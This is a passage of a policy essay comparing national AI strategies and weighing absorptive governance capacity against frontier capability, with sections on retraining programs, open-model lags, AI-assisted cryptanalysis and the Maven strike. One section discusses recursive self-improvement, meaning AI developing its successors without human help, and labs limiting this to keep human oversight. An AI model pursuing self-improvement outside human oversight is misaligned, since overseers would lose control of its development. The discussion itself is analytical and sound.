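| β₂ is clearly larger than β₁ | Absorption matters more, for a country that is average on both |
| β₃ is positive | Each makes the other more valuable, so poor absorption wastes a technical lead |
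| β₃ is negative | Absorption helps most where capability is low |

To show that β₂ is larger than β₁, researchers would have to test the difference between them. It isn't enough for β₂ to be statistically significant when β₁ is not, since β₁ may just be estimated less precisely. A positive β₃ also doesn't show which factor matters more, because it increases the effect of both.

Even knowing whether β₁ or β₂ is larger isn't enough to predict which of two countries will gain more. Suppose β₁ is 0.4, β₂ is 0.3 and β₃ is 0.2, and the two countries have the same income. A leader with C = 2 and A = 0 gains 0.8. A follower with C = 1 and A = 1 gains 0.9, which is more than the leader even though capability has the larger coefficient. If the leader's capability is 3 instead, it gains 1.2 and does better than the follower. A claim that capability or absorptive capacity matters more therefore needs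 to specify how far apart the countries are on each.

### Why the test can't settle the question yet

Only seven countries in the data have frontier models, so β₁ and β₃ would depend heavily on the United States and China, and dropping either could reverse the result. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle 2026) proposes a measure of national AI power that would spread countries out more. It combines total computing capacity with the number of frontier models in the newest generation, in the last three generations and overall. The measure is notional and has no country scores yet. It also counts foreign models that a country has acquired, with a separate ratio for how much of the total the country controls. A test would have to use only the part the country controls, or a country that rents American models would appear to have frontier capability of its own.

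The effect of absorption is also hard to separate from that of income. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty in β₂ is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were unrelated. With 100 countries, and most of the variation in outcomes caused by other influences, an effect would have to be nearly half a standard deviation for researchers to distinguish it from zero. Leaving income out would make the estimate look more precise, but β₂ would then include the benefits of being rich.

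Absorption could look less important than capability only because the data on it are worse. Researchers can count chips and models more reliably than they can measure how well a government corrects its rules, so errors in the absorption score would probably bias the comparison toward capability. Random error in a score pulls its coefficient toward zero, and controlling for income makes this worse because it removes real differences between countries and leaves the noise.

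Success with AI may also increase a country's absorptive capacity. A country that profits from AI can afford better regulators and more retraining, and its citizens may come to trust the government more. Measuring absorptive capacity before 2022 would rule out the simplest version of this, but an older cause, such as a long history of honest government, could still have produced both the high score and the later success.

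Finally, a test today could find the leader ahead even if the claim is true. ChatGPT is only four years old, and most firms have seen little effect on productivity. In the earlier illustration, a follower with slightly lower costs took almost ten years to overtake the leader, even when the costs of AI were very high.

### Narrower tests

Researchers could start by excluding countries with frontier models. Denmark, Singapore and the Emirates can all use the same American systems, so domestic frontier models can't explain differences in what they gain. This comparison would help show whether absorption matters, but not how much a technical lead is worth.

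Researchers could also compare industries within each country, as Juhász and colleagues did for Meiji Japan. If absorption matters, industries where AI is very useful should pull further ahead of other industries in countries that score high on absorptive capacity. This comparison would remove any effect of national wealth that is equal across industries. It would miss harm outside those industries, such as long spells of unemployment among the people they lay off.

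Whichever test they choose, researchers should publish their scores and predictions before the results are known. Ding's critics complained that he could choose the decisive technology after seeing which country had won. Anyone who builds an index of absorption in 2040 could likewise choose its measures to fit the outcome.

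## What current national AI strategies do about disruption

Governments have made plans for AI without a good measure of absorptive capacity. Most of the main national strategies mention the harm AI could do to workers or public services. But promising to deal with disruption is easy, so plans need to be distinguished from what each government has funded and what it has carried out. So far, governments have done much more to spread AI than to prepare for its consequences.

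### Whether governments see managing risk as an advantage

Jackson found that American, Chinese and European AI strategies all include measures to reduce AI risk, but that none treats being better at this than other countries as a source of national advantage.

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) compares AI competition to the space race and aims for global dominance. But it attributes slow adoption, especially in fields such as healthcare, partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It also recommends research on making AI more reliable, so that the government can use it in high-stakes national security work. So the administration accepts that reducing risk helps a country use AI, even if it doesn't expect to beat China that way.

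NSCAI, a commission that Congress created to advise on AI and national security, came closer to Jackson's view in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. It expected the nation with the "most resilient and productive economic base" to be best placed to lead the world.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes a system for managing AI risks from development to use, and its AI+ policy calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Jackson found no sign in either document that China expects these measures to give it an edge over other countries. The European Union's approach focuses heavily on safety, but not on relative advantage.

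Europe is a partial exception. In 2019 Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe". He was talking about making products that people trust, a use of safety that Jackson deliberately leaves out.

The omission could affect budgets. A government that sees help for displaced workers as social spending will weigh it against pensions and hospitals, but one that sees it as part of international competition may weigh it against subsidies for chip factories. Jackson recommends the second approach, partly because of the risk of unrest. Small incidents of violence have already occurred. In April 2026, for example, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis politician after a vote on a data center.

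### Six possible American strategies

Mazarr and Agachi offer six archetypal strategies for the United States, each built around a different national goal. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a ChatGPT-written summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, lists the goals and main risks. The examples in the last column below are a rough classification of current policies, not Mazarr and Agachi's own.

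| Goal | Main risk | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in AI technology | Rivals copy or match the best models | American export controls on chips |
| Spread AI through the economy | Disruption or safety failures slow adoption | China's AI+ initiative |
| Become the hub of the world's AI infrastructure | Other countries resist depending on one supplier | American plans to export AI to allies |
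| Make AI safe at home | Slower innovation | The EU's AI Act |
| Share the benefits among citizens | Inequality and distrust persist anyway | Singapore's training credits |
| Share the benefits with the world | High cost, and competition from China | Britain's proposed Manchester Compact |

Absorptive governance capacity combines spreading AI, making it safe and sharing the benefits at home. The American Action Plan has sections on all three, but its main headings are innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, so it gives most weight to technological leadership and becoming the global hub.

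Other countries mix goals too. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* analyzed 56 national AI strategies and questioned the familiar division of the world into American, Chinese and European models. How a government regulates AI doesn't determine what it wants to achieve with it, or vice versa.

### The United States

The Action Plan promises that AI will complement Americans' work instead of replacing it, but also prepares for job losses. It tells agencies to prioritize AI skills in existing education and training programs and to let employers pay for AI training tax-free. It also asks the Department of Labor to fund rapid retraining for people displaced by AI and to help states identify them.

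The plan does not ask for new money for this retraining. The department is to use available discretionary funding, and states are to run pilot programs under existing laws. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* says the key proposals across the whole plan similarly rely on tools the federal government already has. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) reports that the plan also leaves out pay, discrimination and other legal problems that can arise when employers use AI.

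Retraining may be a weak basis for the plan. In 2017 Kenneth Fortson and colleagues published a large randomized trial of the predecessor of the program the plan relies on. Over two and a half years, jobseekers who could get government-funded training earned no more than those who could get only other help. One-to-one help from employment staff did raise earnings. If that is still true, the government might do more good by hiring advisers than by paying for courses.

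The plan's most distinctive idea for workers is a research hub to track AI's effects on jobs. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* explains why this could be valuable. Some economists expect only modest effects on employment in the near term, while others and several leading AI developers think large effects are possible within one to five years. A government that can't tell which is happening may react too late.

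Progress on the hub has been slow. The government technology news site FedScoop reports that the Labor Department has concentrated on recruiting companies with useful data, many of which had never shared it with the government in this way. The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page names 41 founding partners, including LinkedIn, Walmart and OpenAI, but still describes the hub's work in the future tense. In spring 2026, an official told FedScoop that the data portal would open in "the coming months". The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to start surveying the public's use of AI in January 2027, a year and a half after the Action Plan.

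Some other workforce measures have moved faster. The Labor Department released an AI literacy guide in February 2026, which will be part of its new AI workforce hub, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. CSET's *Promises and Progress* describes a broader workforce strategy, published in August 2025, that would expand apprenticeships. It also describes an order to plan for a million apprentices.

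The federal government has put some money into preparing people for AI. The National Science Foundation will make up to $224 million available for a program that gives workers and businesses access to AI tools and training (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor, National Science Foundation announce collaborative efforts*). A new nonprofit, RAISE US, is starting with more than twice that, over $500 million, and will test new kinds of training and incentives with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

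Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor, founded RAISE US. Raimondo told Boak that a country that wants to lead in AI has to make sure its democracy survives the resulting unemployment. Her view is close to the central claim about absorptive governance capacity, and it now has support from politicians in both parties.

The sums are still tiny compared with the possible disruption. $500 million would compensate 25,000 people at Beraja and Zorzi's estimate of about $20,000 for each worker whose job is automated. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. RAISE US is meant to test ideas rather than compensate workers, so its success will depend on whether governments expand the ones that work.

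The United States has a plan for workers displaced by AI, and officials have begun some of it. Graylin is therefore too harsh in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* when he complains that the country is building a powerful automation technology with "no plan for the workers it will displace". But the plan still lacks enough money to match the risk and a decision about what would trigger larger programs.

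Outside advisers are still asking for some basic measures. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reported on December 2, 2026, that a task force set up by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had made 19 recommendations on matters such as labor data, education and worker support. The task force wants governments, employers and others to design or implement them within 12 to 24 months. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) would give researchers better access to federal labor data and improve official forecasts of AI's effects on work.

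### China

China's AI+ initiative, which its cabinet announced in August 2025, mainly aims to spread the use of AI. It calls for the "penetration" of AI agents, AI-equipped devices and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but does not explain how to measure penetration. The cabinet also told officials to assess the risk that AI applications pose to employment and to steer investment toward uses that create jobs.

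In October 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan called for better early warning of the effects of new technology on employment. In January 2026, the labor ministry said it would issue a policy on AI and jobs. China has made job displacement part of its central planning, but the warnings will be useful only if someone is ready to act on them.

The government's training targets are more definite. It plans to subsidize more than 30 million training places from 2025 to the end of 2027, mostly in skills unrelated to AI. That is about 10 million places a year for an urban workforce of more than 470 million, and one worker can fill several places.

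China has also protected some workers through employment law. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized the case of a mapping company that dismissed a manual data collector after switching to AI. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to fulfill. The arbitrators decided that this provision didn't apply because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so the dismissal was illegal. The authorities suggested that employers retrain or reassign such workers.

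Rulings like this could prevent sudden mass layoffs. But unlike Denmark's system, they protect the job, so a Chinese firm may adopt AI more slowly, or adopt it and pay people to do very little. It may also avoid hiring young workers. Many workers lack this protection because they work informally or for online platforms. About 246 million people had unemployment insurance in 2024, or roughly half the urban workforce, and rural migrants are among the least likely to have it.

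### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission launched its Apply AI strategy in October 2025 to increase the use of AI in about ten industries and in public services, with about €1 billion from existing programs. The strategy includes training and a body to monitor AI's effects, including on employment, but most of it is about adoption.

In November 2026 the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected to build seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centers, for about €30 billion. Comparing this with the €1 billion makes Europe look more neglectful of workers than it is, because national governments pay for most unemployment benefits and training. Many already offer displaced workers far more than the United States does.

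The EU has had a fund for displaced workers since 2007, and it has covered job losses from automation since 2021. But it usually helps only when at least 200 workers lose their jobs in one company, or in one industry and area, within a few months. AI might instead remove two or three jobs at each of several hundred firms. The fund could miss these workers for much the same reason that American trade assistance missed most of the people it was meant to help.

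Britain's newest plan is an international "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham proposed on November 30, 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Under it, countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

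These announcements are too recent to have produced results. If the Compact works, it will benefit every country, so it will do little for Britain's relative position. The committee could help more, because AI's effects on jobs, schools and public safety fall under different ministries, and a prime minister can settle disputes between them.

Under its main program for workers, Britain has promised to teach 10 million of them basic AI skills by 2030. Some of the free courses take less than 20 minutes. They may help people start using AI, but someone who has lost an occupation needs much more.

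### Singapore

Singapore has gone furthest in turning its plans into programs that people use. Its 2023 AI strategy aimed to raise the number of AI specialists to 15,000, and in 2024 the government committed more than S$1 billion over five years to AI computing, talent and industry. In February 2026 it announced a National AI Council, chaired by the prime minister. It also announced a merger of the agencies for training and job placement, which is sensible because training is of little use if it doesn't lead to a job.

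Singapore's training system, SkillsFuture, began in 2015, long before generative AI. In 2024 every citizen aged 40 or over received S$4,000 to spend on approved courses. Those who study full-time can also get half of their previous pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. This helps people with families and mortgages, who can't afford to stop working to attend most retraining programs. Since April 2025, lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs have been able to get up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work.

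Participation in training with SkillsFuture support is high, at about 555,000 people in 2024, or more than a fifth of the resident workforce. It is less clear how much the training helps people move into new jobs. The government has reported that somewhat more than half of those who completed its career transition courses found a new job within six months, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have found one anyway.

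International evidence suggests that six months is also too soon to judge. In 2018 David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 studies of programs for the unemployed. They found that the average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year and grew after two or three years, especially for training. Singapore would need to follow its trainees for several years and compare them with similar people who did not train.

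In 2017 the authorities discovered that a criminal syndicate had used fake companies and trainees to obtain about S$40 million from SkillsFuture. The government then tightened its checks. More than a third of Singapore's workers are foreigners, who don't receive the credits, so other countries would handle part of the transition, as in the United Arab Emirates.

The table below summarizes what each government has done about disruption, leaving out programs that mainly promote adoption.

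| | Planned | Funded | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rapid retraining, a hub for labor data, more apprentices | Mostly existing budgets, plus a private nonprofit | AI literacy guide and data partnerships |
| China | Employment risk assessments, early warning, a policy on AI and jobs | 30 million training places, mostly not about AI | Rulings against replacing workers with AI |
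| European Union | Monitoring of AI's effects | Small fund for mass layoffs | Help for some displaced workers since 2007 |
| Britain | Manchester Compact, basic skills for 10 million workers | Free short courses | Some courses, a new Cabinet committee |
| Singapore | Merger of training and job agencies | Training credits, allowances and income support | 555,000 people in training in 2024 |

### Whether central direction helps a country absorb shocks

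Some people expect China's political system to cope better with AI than that of the United States, because China's leaders can accept short-term losses without facing an election and can order banks, state-owned companies and local governments to act together.

China's reform of its state-owned companies is probably the best historical evidence for this. From the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, these companies shed roughly 30 million workers. The government set up re-employment centers that paid laid-off workers a living allowance for up to three years and offered them training. The economy kept growing quickly, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Many elected governments would not have survived job losses on that scale.

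The workers did less well. John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai surveyed five large Chinese cities at the end of 2001 and found that unemployment had reached double figures in all of them. Older workers and women suffered most. Public assistance reached only a limited share of those who had lost their jobs, and most help came from private sources such as relatives. Large protests took place in the northeastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang in 2002, and the authorities jailed some of the organizers.

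China absorbed the shock, if that means continuing to grow, partly by leaving families to bear the costs and by suppressing complaints. The same approach might be harder now. Growth is much slower, so there are fewer new jobs for displaced workers, and after decades of small families, they have fewer relatives to support them.

AI could make unrest easier to suppress. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This might spare China some of the damage from riots, but it would also make discontent harder to notice.

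Observers can also give central direction too much credit for China's progress in AI. Graylin, who has worked in the technology industry in both China and the United States, describes Chinese AI as a commercial market in which companies compete fiercely to survive. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before its models became famous in January 2025. Chinese companies released their models openly for commercial reasons, such as attracting customers and researchers, rather than as part of a national strategy. The state can still redirect companies, for example by pushing leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

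Graylin sees one advantage in the Chinese system, which is faster approval. Approving an AI model for sensitive American military work can take more than a year, while Chinese agencies have far fewer delays. That would help China adopt AI faster, but it could also let through more faulty systems.

### Whether open societies correct their mistakes better

The argument for open societies is that they find out about problems sooner. Journalists can report failures, courts can order the government to stop, and voters can remove leaders who refuse to change course.

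China's famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people, is an extreme example of what can happen without these checks. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed in 2015 that rural China had enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. The government set each region's grain quota in advance, based on expected production, and could not adjust it when harvests fell short. It took the largest shares from productive regions, and more people died there than in less productive ones. Officials had little reason to report bad harvests.

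Today's China is far richer and better informed, but bad news can still be hard to publish. In June 2023, the official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3%. The government then stopped publishing the rate for several months and resumed with a new measure that excluded students. The change was defensible because most students aren't looking for full-time work, but its timing made the statistics harder to trust. Those statistics would show whether AI was taking jobs from people starting their careers.

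*Where Did All the Growth Go?*, a 1999 paper by the economist Dani Rodrik, looked at a larger group of countries to explain why growth collapsed in some after the economic shocks of the 1970s but not in others. Shocks did more damage where groups fought over who should bear the losses, so growth fell most in countries with deep social divisions and weak institutions for managing conflict. Rodrik measured these institutions by democratic rights, the rule of law, the quality of government and spending on social insurance.

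This is some of the best support for the general idea of absorptive governance capacity, because it concerns the ability to manage a disruption rather than to invent or adopt something. It is weaker evidence for democracy in particular, because the institutions tend to occur together and it is hard to tell which of them made the difference.

Democracies can also be slow to correct harm that falls on a small group. The Americans who lost their jobs to Chinese imports had a free press, independent courts and the right to vote, but they received little compensation. If AI displaces a few occupations at a time, democratic governments may treat those workers the same way. They would probably respond faster if AI threatened most voters at once.

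### How Chinese local officials carry out central orders

Central direction works only if local officials do what the center wants and report the results honestly. Chinese officials have strong incentives to please their superiors, which can lead them to report success where there is none.

Air pollution is a good test because machines can check what officials report. Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied China's replacement of manually reported readings with automatic monitors that sent data directly to the central government. Reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35%, though air quality had not suddenly worsened, so local officials had apparently been hiding much of the problem. The case supports both sides of the argument, since local officials misled the central government for years, but it eventually found a technical solution and imposed it nationwide.

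China is also known for testing policies in a few places before adopting them nationally, which ought to help it correct mistakes. Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected data on more than 600 such experiments since 1980. Over 80% took place in areas richer than average, and local politicians put in extra resources to make them succeed. The central government did not fully allow for this, so some policies worked less well in the rest of the country. If China tests AI retraining in Shenzhen or Hangzhou, it may learn little about what would happen in a poor inland city.

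Something similar has happened with AI infrastructure. After China's central government made computing power a priority, many local governments supported new data centers whether or not they had customers. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80% of the new capacity was unused. That July, President Xi Jinping complained that every province seemed to want projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The central government noticed the problem only after a lot of money had gone into the data centers.

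The AI+ targets carry the same risk. An official who has to show 70% penetration by 2027 can count every office with a chatbot, even if nobody uses it. Employment risk assessments could also become a formality, since an official who finds a serious risk may have to delay a project that superiors want. China could therefore report meeting all its targets while learning little about how AI affects its workers.

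Elected governments have their own versions of this problem, such as counting people who take short online courses as trained workers, but reporters, opposition politicians and independent researchers can usually check the claims, though not always in time. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959 and restricts the press, yet the country has some of the most developed programs for displaced workers. Denmark and the United States are both democracies but treat unemployed workers very differently. A country's political system therefore seems to be a worse guide to how well it will handle AI's effects on work than whether its officials get accurate information and have money ready to act on it.

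## When frontier capability outweighs absorptive capacity

Accurate information and available funds help a government only if it has time to use them. People who think frontier capability decides the competition expect governments to run out of time. In their view, AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, and the leader will pull so far ahead that followers never benefit from having governed AI better.

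### The argument for a compounding lead

The argument is that as AI systems take over more of the research inside AI companies, they help produce better systems, which speed up the research again. A country that starts this process a few months before its rivals could soon be years ahead of them. It could then use its systems to break into their computer networks, defend against their weapons and stop them from catching up. A follower with better retraining programs and safety inspectors would still be waiting for their benefits. This is the fast-growth case in the earlier arithmetic, where a follower with lower costs never catches up.

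Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In a January 2025 essay defending export controls on chips, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, a temporary American lead might become durable.

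Supporters of this view can accept most of what Ding found about electricity and machine tools, but reply that AI can help design better AI, whereas electric motors could not design better motors. AI's small effect on national output doesn't worry them, because a leading lab can use its own models in research as soon as they are ready, without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganize. If that research produces a decisive advantage, slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters.

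### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI is already speeding up AI research, though nobody is sure by how much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate for models from all developers was 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

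Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers.

The labs' own measures are harder to interpret. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one such measure. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organization, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this measures running time, not discoveries. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results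 to pursue. The agents' abilities are also uneven. They finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The tasks that AI can't do limit how much it speeds up the rest. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, and the steps have to follow one another, the whole process becomes

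1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose AI takes over half of the work and does it instantly. Research is then only twice as fast, because people still do the other half at the old speed. If AI takes over 90%, research is ten times as fast, and at 95% it is twenty times as fast. So research could speed up modestly for years and then very suddenly, once AI can do the last few tasks. A shortage of chips for experiments could still hold it back.

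The labs might also choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei called for a slower pace in September. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how labs could set limits to avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

### Whether the American lead is growing

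Faster research doesn't by itself put followers further behind in time. If Chinese labs follow the same path as American ones three months later, they stay three months behind at any speed. What changes is how much progress those three months contain. If x(t) is the leader's capability at time t and T is the lag, the gap in capability is

x(t) − x(t − T)

Suppose the leader's research speed doubles every year. At first, a three-month lag equals about three months of progress at the original pace. Three years later, the same lag equals about 22 months of progress at that original pace.

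The lag itself grows only if the leader moves through each level of capability faster than the follower does. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides a way to check this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each major one, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index.

| Open model | Country | Weights released | Days behind at release |
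|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The best Chinese open model was 64 days behind American labs when it came out in November 2026. If American labs had moved through each level 20% faster than Chinese ones, the lag would have grown by about two months a year, from DeepSeek-R1's 130 days to about 240 by then. By December 3 the model was 93 days behind, because the count rises every day until a better open model appears.

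This is evidence against a compounding lead so far, but it has weaknesses. Raschka could compare only public models, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In May 2026, for example, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had used an internal model to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The results also depend on the test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn that every benchmark is a product of its era. They also find, however, that the best open models can now do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

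The last weakness is that Chinese labs may owe some of their speed to distillation, or training a model to imitate a better one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, cites a Mozilla estimate from earlier in the fall that put the gap for open-weight models at four months. If the nine-month forecast is right, the gap will widen over the next year.

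Even a constant lag now matters more than it used to, because progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. At this pace, 93 days bring as much progress as about six months did earlier.

### From better models to a decisive advantage

A research lead affects the balance of power only if the leader can use it for something important before it disappears. Cyberattacks are probably the best example, because a small team can use a new model to carry them out without reorganizing an army.

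AI results in cryptography show how frontier capability could outweigh absorptive capacity. HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day. A similar attack on a widely used system could have exposed a great deal of secret information before anyone replaced the system.

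In September, people using AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring a number used to test RSA, a common encryption method. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the record rose from 829 bits to 896. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said many organizations with large numbers of data center chips could now break 1024-bit keys. American standards ruled out keys of that size for most federal uses after 2013, so the people most at risk are those who never replaced them. The agents adapted existing open-source software, which suggests other countries with enough chips could do the same.

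A country that leads in cyberattack also has to protect itself. If its model finds a flaw in widely used software, its own banks and hospitals probably have the same flaw. The country can keep the flaw secret and use it, but then a rival with a slightly older model may find it too. A country that repairs its systems quickly has more freedom to attack, so part of the leader's advantage depends on its absorptive capacity.

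The length of the lead also matters. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A lead of three or four months in AI is much shorter, and slow approvals may keep American forces from using the best model during that time. But nuclear weapons could not help design better ones, so the comparison is of little use for judging an AI lead that compounds.

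### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a more general theory of when a military innovation changes the balance of power. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarizes it, a state that wants to adopt an innovation needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

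The money and organizational change an innovation requires determine how fast it spreads and who gains from it. Rich states can adopt an expensive innovation first if it fits their existing organizations, but a newcomer may do better than an established power when an innovation is cheap and requires people to abandon old habits. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but the United States and Japan were better at building their navies around it.

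Under the theory, the first state to master an innovation can also keep its advantage over followers for a long time if the innovation needs difficult changes, because others find it hard to copy. That state may not be the one that invented it.

Horowitz applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If militaries can adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly and the first country to use it will gain little. If military uses need their own specialized research, leading powers such as the United States and China could gain more by moving first. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs but the government would adopt them slowly, while China might make them later but adopt them faster.

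In *Engines of power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe describe how Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* finds that AI already plays a growing role in intelligence analysis but may spread more slowly into physical systems such as autonomous drones. AI could eventually make the theory less useful if it can plan and run operations without much retraining of the people around it.

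### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, may be an example of AI capability exceeding an organization's ability to manage it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

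A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers could have checked many of them beforehand, and several teams could have worked at once. Even so, keeping a list that long accurate takes a lot of people, and a system that suggests targets faster doesn't provide more people to do that work.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei told reporters in June that a person makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Militaries have made this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States blamed on outdated maps and databases.

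The case is therefore not yet evidence that Maven caused the deaths or that slower targeting would have prevented them. But if the press reports are right, the American military had acquired the ability to strike quickly without building an equal ability to check targets. Supporters of the capability-first view could accept this and still consider the speed of the attack a military advantage.

### How much time governments have

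Governments have had less time to prepare for new AI capabilities than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

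| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can do with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours in April 2026 |
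| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

A government that planned for the FrontierMath result to arrive in 2030 would have been more than three years late, which is as long as some states take to write and introduce an AI law. When a capability arrives this much earlier than expected, agility helps a government more, but even a very agile one may not have enough time.

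Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their forecasts were less accurate about how fast the technology would improve than about how fast the economy would change. AI's slow spread through firms has given governments some extra time to prepare for labor transitions, but much less to prepare for cyberattacks, where a new capability can do harm soon after it exists.

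Todd's scoring covers a limited set of questions, many of them about benchmarks and some chosen because Todd had answered them. Todd attributes some of the errors to many forecasters being unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. People who have learned from that mistake may not repeat it, so the next forecasts could predict progress that is too fast.

### Access to models and chips

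A country can absorb only the AI it can obtain. A Danish company that uses American models online can have a new one on the day of its release, so in practice it has no lag. But its access depends on decisions in the United States. If an American lab keeps its best model for its own research, or shares it only with its own government, Denmark's institutions make no difference until somebody else builds an equivalent.

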